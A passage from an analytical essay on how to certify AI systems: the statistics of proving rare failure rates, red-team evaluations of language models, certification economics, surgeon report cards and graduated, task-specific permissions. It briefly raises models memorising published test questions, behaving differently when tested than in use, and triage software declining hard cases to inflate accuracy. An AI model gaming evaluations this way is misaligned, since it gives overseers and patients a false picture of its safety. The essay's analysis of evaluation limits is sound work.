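| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileages in the last row give an 80% chance of proving the cars' advantage. For deaths, a 50% chance would take about five billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

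Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the shortest of these distances for deaths. Its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. They were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance variation in a count of 185 could move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way. The estimate for human drivers is a bigger source of doubt, but it would have to be several times too high to cancel the advantage.

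In an independent study covering about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars also crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But this result is an average over several cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

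The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. The requirement at that rate is 250 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven farther than that, but its record includes one death. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the others died. Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts here because the human rate includes deaths regardless of blame. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. The comparison is also rough because the national rate covers every kind of road, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.

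If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, it takes far fewer than 11 billion miles to show it. *Driving to Safety* used a bell-curve approximation for its larger figures, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But for cars with a death rate 80% below the 2024 average, the same formula gives about 160 million miles, which is too low because even a record with no deaths needs 250 million. An exact calculation gives about 525 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. Waymo would reach that total in the second half of 2027 at the rate of 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

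Kalra and Paddock were still right that this evidence would come after deployment. Waymo could collect it only because regulators had already let its cars carry passengers.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the evidence

The 95% in these calculations is a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead derives the standard of proof from how bad a wrong approval would be. Kaur calculates how strong the evidence is when a red team tries to make a model do something harmful and every attempt fails.

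The calculation compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers at a rate p, with an acceptable one, which does so half as often. After n independent attempts without harm, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Suppose approving an unsafe model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Approval has the lower expected cost once the odds that the model is unsafe fall below 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the regulator therefore needs

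Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

With a cost ratio of 100 and even odds beforehand, Λ must be 0.01 or less. That requires 915 tests when p is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. These numbers are about three times what the rule of three gives, partly because the regulator wants stronger proof and partly because telling p from half of p takes more tests than ruling out p alone.

The numbers look precise but depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time for a harm rate of 0.1%.

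| Assumption | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 9,204 |
| A wrong approval costs 1,000 times as much as a delay | about 13,800 |
| The regulator is 90% sure beforehand that the model is acceptable | about 4,800 |
| An acceptable model is ten times safer than an unsafe one, instead of twice | about 5,100 |
| One attempt succeeds | about 10,600 |
| Prompts come in groups of 25 variations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group | about 31,300 |

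The regulator's prior opinion is the hardest of these to defend, because a developer and a critic could sincerely start from very different odds. The cost ratio is also a judgement, but an authority can at least publish it and apply it to every developer.

The last row matters because test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. Repeated runs cause a similar problem. Anthropic's testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for Claude 2, but the report gave only the number of prompts that had produced a harmful response, which was four. The rate per response would better describe what users receive, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

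AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to be informative about harms that occur 1% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would still have a 59% chance of producing no failures on the test. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions, far fewer than 9,204. Kaur concludes that these tests are informative about common harms, but that developers should stop citing them as evidence about very rare ones.

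### A certificate for a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl would base authorization on a measured failure rate. An authority would first set δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and the operating domain, which is the set of inputs and conditions the authorization covers. They compare δ to a speed limit, which also implies that society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Sampling cannot determine what δ should be, so they want the authority to choose it publicly before anyone tests the system.

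Their example is a system that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The test has these steps:

1. The tester picks a photograph in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many randomly altered copies, for instance with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise.
2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
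3. The tester checks whether these confidence scores follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. The tester repeats this for other photographs of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. Approval is still pass-fail, but a pass now means that a certain kind of failure is rarer than a published limit under published conditions. Other people can repeat the test without access to the system's internals.

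For the braking system, Levy and Perl take δ to be one failure in a billion hours. They divide this between glare, scratches and noise, giving each a weight for how often drivers encounter it. They call this a proof of concept, but it is a worked design with no measured results, and they don't calculate how many photographs it would take. Their margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a confidence level of 1 − α and a margin t requires

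n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if each photograph counted as an hour of driving. It is inefficient for rare events because it takes no account of how rare they are. For a limit of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, it requires about 1.5 million photographs, while the rule of three requires 2,995 tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very cautious and could keep safe systems off the market.

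Assuming that scores follow a bell curve can make failures look much rarer than they are. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, where the tester has no data. A logistic curve looks much like a bell curve over most of its range, and a check on a hundred scores often can't distinguish the two. But on the logistic curve, the probability of an event that extreme is about one in 53,000.

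Levy and Perl report that the scores often fail the bell-curve check when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the result of an exhaustive count, and within 1% on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. That accuracy is good enough when about 5% of altered inputs cause a failure, but it can't confirm a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. If the scores don't fit the curve, the tester can narrow the operating domain and leave the rest uncertified, or count every case, which is feasible only for small problems.

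The test also starts from photographs that the system already gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the system misses in clear pictures. An authority would therefore need an ordinary accuracy test as well.

Averaging over a category can again hide the group on which a system does worst. Suppose 1% of the photographs show people in wheelchairs, and the system fails on 10% of the altered copies of those photographs and 0.01% of the altered copies of the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.11%, so it would pass if the limit were 0.2%. Triage system B passes in the same way. The authority could give wheelchair users their own category and limit, but only if somebody thought of them beforehand.

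### Learning more from fewer tests

Most random tests cover easy cases. Testers can instead search for the conditions in which a system fails and concentrate on those. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes its own method for doing this in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. In one experiment, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that may brake suddenly. A statistical model predicts which combinations of speed and distance lead to a crash. The testers try the combinations whose predicted outcomes are least certain and update the model with each result.

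Once they know roughly where the failures are, the testers sample that region more heavily. The raw failure rate is then much too high, so they correct it by importance sampling. Each result gets a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is how often situation x occurs in normal driving and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test.

For example, suppose one situation in 1,000 involves a very short distance at high speed, and the car crashes in 10% of those. The overall crash rate is one in 10,000. If the testers run 1,000 tests in those situations, they will see about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/1,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Random testing would need over a million tests to be as precise.

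The saving depends on knowing where the failures are and how common the dangerous situations are in real life. If drivers actually follow too closely in one situation in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. If the car also crashes in one in 5,000 of the supposedly safe situations, the testers will miss two thirds of all crashes. DNV therefore recommends drawing part of the sample from normal driving. This precaution is sensible but limited, since 1,000 such tests would have only an 18% chance of revealing the crashes in supposedly safe situations. The simulator must also behave like a real car.

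DNV found that the method gave tighter bounds than random testing for both the car and a drone that had to stay within a safe altitude range. The method is harder to apply to language models, because nobody knows how likely each message is and there is no natural measure of distance between messages.

A skilled red team can also learn more from each attempt. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Three independent failed campaigns reduce the odds by more than the hundredfold that otherwise took 9,204 prompts. But a team that breaks into every model equally often provides no evidence about which ones are unsafe. To measure the 90%, the team must practise on models that are known to be unsafe. A campaign in which an expert learns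 from 100 successive prompts counts as one trial instead of 100.

Testers can sometimes learn about failures they have never seen by extrapolating from extreme values. Engineers do this when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. They choose a high threshold u and fit a curve to the results beyond it, usually

P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

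where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail shrinks. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose triage software delays 1% of 10,000 patients by more than two hours, and these delays exceed two hours by half an hour on average. If ξ = 0, one patient in 300,000 will be delayed by more than six hours. If ξ = 0.2 and the average is the same, the rate is one in 24,000. The hospital has only 100 long delays from which to estimate ξ, which gives a standard error of about 0.1, so it can't confidently choose between the two rates.

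Extrapolation also assumes that extreme failures come from the same process as milder ones. This is plausible for floods, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than gradually getting worse under stress. A program might never delay a patient by more than three hours, then lose a patient's record because it can't read a date format. The method also doesn't work for answers that are either right or wrong, because they have no near misses to extrapolate from.

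### When old evidence no longer applies

All of these calculations, like the guarantees from conformal risk control, assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose software gets 2,995 random cases right, three of which belong to a rare type. The hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one case in 1,000 fails overall, but with only three successes on the rare type, it can't rule out a failure rate of 63% for that type. If the rare type grew to 5% of cases, the overall failure rate could exceed 3%.

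Test questions may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts within a set were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. Those messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show that the sets fail to represent real attacks. But finding no failures on one kind of input doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be on another, unless the tester can justify a connection between them.

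Updates raise a similar problem, because each one produces a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a correction can introduce a new fault with worse consequences than the old one, and that engineers regain confidence only by running the corrected program for a long time. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, so they support the current version only if one assumes that updates have generally not made the cars more dangerous. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every significant update.

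The hospital can still use some of its evidence about the old version if it runs both versions on the same new cases. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of cases where the two disagree and the new version is wrong, so doctors need to check only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 40 cases out of 30,000 and the new version is right each time, the update probably adds no more than one failure per 10,000 cases. This works well for small updates, but a new model that answers many cases differently needs a full test.

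Reusing the old test cases would be cheaper, but developers may already have seen them. A developer may train a model on published questions, or correct the failures from one test and then submit the system to the same test again. The second result can be perfect even if the system still fails just as often on similar cases. If a model has memorized the answers to 2,000 of 2,995 questions, passing the remaining 995 supports a failure-rate limit of only about three in 1,000, and the hospital won't know which questions those are. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test questions secret and control access to them. They would also need a steady supply of new questions, since every failure they explain to a developer reveals part of the test. Even with secret questions, a system may behave differently when tested than when in use.

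## When a simple pass mark is the better rule

Critics of pass-fail gates rely on an argument with five premises, though they seldom list them:

1. A pass-fail gate keeps one bit of information, a yes or a no. This is true of many public records, although examiners often hold more detail themselves.
2. Systems that pass still differ in how likely they are to fail. The evidence for this is strong for both doctors and AI.
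3. These differences affect how much harm people suffer. They clearly do when every copy of a program has the same weak spot, while doctors' examination scores account for little of the variation in patients' deaths.
4. An authority can measure the differences at an acceptable cost. It often can for common failures, but not for very rare ones.
5. Decisions improve when people use the measurements.

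Economists have found several situations in which knowing more makes a decision worse, so the last premise can fail even though it looks the safest.

### The value of knowing more

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a result that supports the critics. Suppose one person sees a signal s, such as a test score, and then chooses an action a. The best result the person can expect is

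V = Σ P(s) × max<sub>a</sub> E[u(a) | s],

where P(s) is the probability of the signal and u(a) is the benefit of the action. Merging several signals into one, as an examiner does by turning every score above 90 into a pass, can never raise V. Someone with the detailed signal can always ignore the detail.

For example, suppose half of the triage systems that pass are like A and half are like B, which is weak on feverish infants, and a nurse triages 85% of those infants correctly.

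- A hospital that knows only that its system passed should leave these infants to the nurse, because the software would be right 77% of the time on average.
- A hospital that knows which system it has can use A and overrule B, which raises the expected accuracy to (95% + 85%) / 2 = 90%.

If the nurse were right 97% of the time, the detail would change nothing, but it would do no harm either.

However, information that rarely changes a decision is worth little. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a study of retired US federal employees who received published ratings of health insurance plans. Only 0.7% changed plans because of the ratings. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 when averaged over all the retirees.

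Blackwell's result also assumes that the information is free and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it. Kamenica, an economist who has reviewed research on this problem, gives three cases where less information can be better even though everyone is rational. A school may help its students find jobs by giving only coarse grades, a map service can reduce congestion by giving drivers vague traffic reports, and revealing only some information about which banks are solvent might make everyone better off.

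If an authority publishes the ten case types it measures, a developer may train its software on those and neglect the rest. A detailed profile of a model's success at different cyberattacks would also show attackers which ones to try. In either case, the authority should still measure the whole distribution, but it has a good reason to publish only its decision.

### Minimum standards when buyers cannot judge quality

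*Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) gives a reason to set a minimum standard where sellers know the quality of their work and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave for better-paid work. Average quality then falls, the price falls with it, and more good sellers leave.

In a simplified version of the model from the blog Healthcare Economist, the quality of triage software is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer whose software has quality q could earn q dollars per case doing something else, and hospitals will pay 1.5 times the average quality. If every developer sells, the average is 50 and the price is $75. Developers above 75 then leave, which lowers the average to 37.5 and the price to about $56, and this continues until nobody is left. With a minimum standard of 40, the average is 70 and the price is $105, so every developer who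 meets the standard stays.

A minimum can be set too high. A standard of 70 would exclude products between 40 and 70 that are worth more to hospitals than they cost to supply, and the total gain from trade would fall by about 39%. Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in some markets, but that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high, since its members gain from having fewer competitors. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that hidden quality is a general problem but finds that a minimum standard may or may not be the right answer.

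Leland's model fits an app that patients download better than software that a hospital buys, because a hospital can test software on its old cases, while a patient has no practical way to judge an app. The model also has only one kind of quality, so it cannot represent B, which is better than A for most patients and much worse for a few. The warning about strict standards doesn't apply to a company that sets a capability threshold for its own models, because a strict threshold would hold back that company but not its rivals. A shared limit, such as the proposed one on perplexity, could hold back rivals too.

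Quality may also depend on effort that buyers cannot see. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a licence as a minimum level of training. Better-trained professionals find it easier to do good work, so a licence can increase total welfare when customers can't observe training. If customers can observe it, the licence makes some people worse off and nobody better off. But telling customers about training also has a drawback, because professionals may train more than is useful to look better than their competitors.

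AI developers make similar hidden investments when they clean data or test for rare errors, which is a reason to regulate how they work, as the EU's AI Act does. They could also compete wastefully, for example by spending heavily to raise a published score from 98% to 99% when the difference hardly matters to patients. But an authority can test software more thoroughly than it can test Shapiro's professionals, so it depends less on rules about inputs.

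Minimum standards also have drawbacks. Hur and colleagues report that state licensing laws covered about 4.5% of American workers in the 1950s, and that about 29% held a licence from some level of government by 2008. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing reduces the total benefit from an occupation by 12% on average. Customers value licensed work more, but this offsets only about 80% of the rise in prices. The loss seems smaller in occupations that most states license, so the estimate is a poor guide to medicine, where the case for a licence is strongest.

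Publishing better information can also raise prices. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found that consumers can be hurt even by being told which practitioners are good, according to Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2018). Prices are lower in a market with some charlatans, which compensates customers for the risk. This argument is reasonable for financial advisers but weaker for triage, because a lower price for the hospital does not compensate the patient whose heart attack the software missed.

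### Certificates that reveal little

Some certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only whether a product passed, which may serve the certifier more than the public. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in certain markets a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller's quality is fixed, and the certifier passes everyone except the very worst. Certified products have an average quality of about 50, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. Every seller will therefore pay up to almost 50 for a certificate, even though it gives buyers almost no information. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

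Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that when sellers can choose their quality, certification encourages better products, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers had full information. In the model in *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), vague reports can also make it easier for a certifier to stay honest when producers offer bribes.

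A government regulator doesn't maximize fees, so Lizzeri's model doesn't describe it well. The model better fits a private assessor that developers choose and pay. Competition among these assessors might not help, because developers could look for the most lenient one. Dranove and Jin give the example of car emissions inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in business.

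*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) makes a better case for pass-fail certificates, because the certifier in its model only wants to inform the public. The paper assumes that certification is voluntary, that applying takes time and trouble, and that sellers know their own quality and cannot change it. A mediocre seller has little reason to apply for a certificate that reveals an exact mediocre score. The seller may apply for a simple pass, because buyers will then assume the product has the average quality of everything that passed.

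Suppose applying for certification costs a seller the equivalent of 40 points of quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller with a quality of 80 gains nothing by applying, because 80 minus the cost leaves 40, the average quality buyers would assume without a certificate. Only sellers above 80 therefore apply. With a pass mark of 50, certified products average 75 and the others 25. This difference of 50 is more than the cost, so every seller above 50 applies. The table also includes an "honours" scheme, which publishes exact scores only for the best products. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between true quality and buyers' estimates.

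| What the certifier publishes | Share of sellers who apply | Typical error of buyers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 21 points |
| A pass at 50 | 50% | 14 points |
| A pass at 40, and exact scores from 80 up | 60% | 10 points |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme in their model is always either a simple pass or the honours scheme, never exact scores for everyone who applies. A simple pass can be the most informative when applying is expensive and most sellers are of low quality. But if applying cost only 10 points in the example, the typical error would be about 3 points with exact scores and still 14 with a pass mark of 50.

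This argument no longer applies when certification is compulsory, because the certifier doesn't have to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that, among environmental labels in wealthy countries, only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five compulsory labels did. The US government considered replacing the exact figures on its compulsory energy label with stars, but its tests showed that consumers learned most from the expected energy cost in dollars.

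The EU's rules for high-risk AI will be compulsory, so those results don't need to be coarse to encourage developers to participate. Encouraging participation is a better reason for coarse results when developers can choose whether to let outsiders examine an AI system, especially if the examination takes months or exposes trade secrets. But the model behind this argument compares coarse and exact reports of a single number, and an exact average of 95.0% would not distinguish A from B any better than a pass does.

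### Published results for heart surgeons

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record. A surgeon could therefore improve a published rate either by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die.

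Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for both effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using records of about 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. Hospitals admit nearly every heart attack patient who reaches them alive, so surgeons could not easily change who was in this group. The researchers compared changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country over the same period.

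Some patients ended up in more suitable hospitals, which is what supporters of publication hope for. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a rough proxy for high quality, treated a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients.

Surgeons also became more selective. Heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have bypass surgery within a year, from a base of 13.1%, but the increase was entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a small balloon. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons had said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published results.

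Sicker patients did worse overall. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with a typical rate of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The evidence that more of them died is weaker, because it depends on when the researchers assume New York's results began to matter. Spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication made patients worse off on balance, at least in the short run.

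Someone who looked only at patients who had the operation would have reached the opposite conclusion. Their death rate fell by about one percentage point, at least partly because they were healthier to begin with.

Dranove and Jin report that after New York published its results, bypass surgery became less common among minority patients relative to white patients. Highly ranked hospitals did not generally gain many patients, but hospitals whose results differed from their reputation did gain or lose patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) reports that Chen and Meinecke found both better care and patient selection when results were public. Keeping results private may therefore prevent the improvement in care as well as the patient selection.

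This evidence is a stronger argument against publishing results carelessly than against measuring them. Dranove and colleagues covered at most the first four years, and they suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a particular operation. Triage software needs the same precaution, because a developer could raise its accuracy by making it decline difficult cases. Declining a case is useful if a nurse sees the patient promptly but harmful if the patient goes home without advice, so the authority should count every patient who asks for help, including those the software turns away.

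### Step 1 without scores

American medical schools have tried something close to the opposite. Step 1 of the USMLE, the US medical licensing examination, tests the sciences behind medicine. Students once received a three-digit score, which hospitals' training programmes used to choose among applicants. The Sheriff of Sodium complains that students spent extraordinary amounts of time and money getting high scores. Since January 2022, the examiners have reported only whether a student passed.

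More students then failed. According to the USMLE's published results, about 4% of first-time candidates from US and Canadian MD programmes failed in 2021, 7% in 2022 and 8% in 2023. The rate for candidates from medical schools in other countries rose from about 18% to 26% and then 28%.

The examiners also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 when they stopped reporting scores. Since scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, this would explain roughly one percentage point of the increase in failures among the North American students. The pandemic had also disrupted teaching. Still, part of the increase probably came from students who would once have studied for a high score and now aimed only to pass, which made them more likely to fail if they had a bad day.

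Evidence on how students changed their study habits is thinner, and much of it comes from surveys at individual schools. The surveys suggest that some of the pressure moved to Step 2, the clinical knowledge examination, which still has a numerical score. Training programmes now rely more on Step 2 when they compare applicants. This may be an improvement, because Step 2 is closer to a doctor's work, but withholding one score did not end the competition for scores.

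Hospitals would probably react the same way if an authority published only that A and B had both passed. They would still need to choose between them and might use a benchmark score from the developer's advertising. An authority that withholds its results should therefore consider whether the numbers hospitals use instead will be better or worse.

### Clarity, cost and gaming

A single published pass mark gives developers legal certainty. A company that scored 88% against a mark of 90% knows why it was refused, and a court can check the decision. It is much harder to challenge a regulator who rejects a system after weighing twenty results in private. This certainty comes from publishing the rule before the test, so a regulator could also provide it with ten published limits, which a court can check as easily as one.

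A stronger objection is that testing the full distribution costs more. If paying a doctor to check each answer costs $10, showing that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases costs about $30,000 overall, but about $1.5 million if the developer has to show it for each of 50 case types. A large company can pay that, but a small one may give up. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that disclosure rules for small public companies in the US drove some of them off the stock market where their shares traded.

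An authority can reduce the cost of testing by building one secret set of cases and using it for every developer. It can also require less testing when mistakes do less harm. For example, when software sorts a clinic's incoming letters, a mistake wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time. An elaborate test would cost more than the errors it prevented, so a single pass mark is the better rule.

More measures also give developers more to bargain over. A company might accept a strict limit on missed heart attacks in return for a loose one on feverish infants. Technical choices can also change the results. Dranove and Jin describe a study in which different methods of adjusting for patients' illnesses produced markedly different hospital rankings from the same data. But a single average doesn't remove the bargaining, because somebody still has to choose the mix of cases. B's developer would have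 reason to argue for a mix with few feverish infants.

Detailed results can look more exact than they are. American schools often have fewer than 100 pupils in a year group, and the margin of error around one school's average score can be as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Readers may ignore such margins. For example, patients responded to changes in hospitals' magazine rankings even after researchers accounted for the underlying scores.

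Coarse grades are a sensible answer to this, but an authority can give each system more than one. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because hygiene improved in restaurants and home kitchens. With a letter grade for each case type, system A would get ten good grades, and system B would get nine excellent ones and a fail. A clinic would learn far more from these grades than from system B's average to three decimal places.

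A pass mark also encourages gaming, because a small change in a result near the mark can decide whether a system passes. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that when teachers marked New York's high-school leaving examinations at their own schools, they inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. Reforms to the marking ended this, and independent testers could similarly prevent a developer from adjusting its own results. Independent testing would not give a developer that has passed with 91% any reason to improve, but this is harmless if the authority has set the mark where further improvement matters little.

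Developers can also put all their effort into whatever the authority measures. Adding measures limits this but does not prevent it. When the US government began publishing some of its quality measures for nursing homes, the homes did not improve significantly on those and got worse on measures that it collected but did not publish. A simple pass mark at least lets a developer stop working on the test after reaching the mark and spend the effort elsewhere. But a pass mark of 90% on the average would let B's developer stop before fixing the tenth type of case.

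## Permission limited by task and granted in stages

A hospital can decide whether to approve system B separately for each of the ten case types, rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. It can let B handle the nine types on which it is right 99% of the time and have nurses handle the tenth. Each decision is still a yes or a no, but a weakness on one type no longer keeps other patients from benefiting from B's advice.

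Within this narrower operating domain, B answers 90% of cases and gets 99% of them right, compared with 95% for system A. A 90% pass mark for average performance hid both this advantage and the weakness.

The hospital's overall result also depends on the nurses. If they get 85% of the tenth type right, the hospital makes about 24 mistakes per 1,000 patients, 9 by B and 15 by nurses. A alone would make 50. But patients of the tenth type, who might be infants with fever, would be better off with A, which gets 95% of them right.

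### When B misses the cases it should pass on

Somebody or something has to recognize the tenth type before B answers. For fever in infants this is easy, because a simple program can check the patient's age and temperature. If the type were early meningitis, nobody could label the case in advance, and B itself would have to recognize the danger. The table assumes that B passes a given share of tenth-type cases, and no others, to the nurses.

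| Share of the tenth type that B passes on | B's accuracy on the cases it keeps | Accuracy on the tenth type, B and nurses together | Mistakes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 85% | 24 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 82% | 27 |
| 50% | 96.9% | 72% | 37 |
| 0% | 95.0% | 59% | 50 |

The benefit of partial recognition in the table depends on the recognized cases being typical. B might instead recognize the textbook cases, which it would have got right anyway, and miss the confusing ones. Suppose it passes on 50 of every 100 tenth-type cases and would have been right about all 50. The nurses get seven or eight of them wrong and B still makes its 41 mistakes on the rest, so the total rises to about 58 per 1,000, which is worse than if B had passed on no cases. The hospital therefore needs to measure B's accuracy on the cases it keeps, as well as how many it passes on.

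The nurses also need time for the extra work. If an outbreak raises the tenth type from 10% to 55% of patients, they will receive 550 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 100.

### Surgeons, trainees and new drivers

A medical licence in the United States covers the whole of medicine, so the licence alone would let a psychiatrist remove an appendix. Hospitals prevent this by granting each doctor privileges to perform specific procedures there. A committee looks at the doctor's training and past cases, colleagues usually watch or review the first few cases under a new privilege, and the hospital reconsiders the doctor's privileges every two or three years.

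There is good evidence that surgical skill is specific to the operation. When surgeons began removing gallbladders through small incisions around 1990, many were already experienced in the open operation. The Southern Surgeons Club (1995) followed 55 surgeons through 8,839 of the new operations and estimated that the chance of injuring the bile duct was 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth, although only 15 injuries occurred. Sahni et al. (2016) found that surgeons who concentrated on one operation had lower death rates than less specialized surgeons who had performed it equally often. Death rates for the most specialized quarter of surgeons were 15% lower than for the least specialized quarter in coronary bypass surgery, and 46% lower in heart valve replacement. Both studies support the assumption behind surgical privileges, but neither tested whether privileges save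 lives.

Medical schools and training programmes use a similar idea, which the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. They divide a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as handing over a patient at the end of a shift. For each activity, supervisors decide whether the trainee may only observe, may act with a supervisor in the room, may act with one nearby, may act alone, or may supervise others. A trainee can be at different levels for different activities. There is little evidence that these decisions protect patients. Gray and colleagues studied supervisors' milestone ratings, which rest on similar judgements, and found that they did not clearly predict deaths.

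The evidence for graduated driving licences is better. A new driver first drives with an experienced adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally without restrictions. A Cochrane review by Russell et al. (2011) found that crashes per person among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year after a state or country introduced such a scheme.

Masten et al. (2011) found less encouraging results across US states. The strictest schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, with no clear change for ages 16 to 19 combined. Perhaps some teenagers waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, or drove too little under them to gain experience. Either way, restrictions can postpone harm without preventing it. A supervised stage for software has the same problem if nobody uses it to find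 and correct errors, because an unchanged program will be no better at the end of the stage.

### Licensing a function or a provider

Several proposals from 2026 would apply these ideas to medical AI. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose setting permission for each pair of a task and an action. They distinguish five levels:

1. The system provides information.
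2. It gives advice.
3. It prepares an action, such as an order for a drug, and a person approves it in each case.
4. It acts within fixed limits without approval in each case.
5. It manages care and adapts its own approach.

B could then work at the fourth level for sprained ankles and only advise on infants. A hospital could also move B down a level when the conditions for its permission no longer hold. Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional, and that advice or case-by-case approval may remain the right level indefinitely. They applied the scheme to existing and hypothetical systems, which shows how to classify a system but not whether the scheme improves care.

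Utah has tried something close to this with software from the company Doctronic, which Politico reported in January 2026 was renewing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The programme excludes injections and drugs for pain and attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. A separate Utah pilot covers acne, so permission to renew prescriptions does not extend to treating skin conditions.

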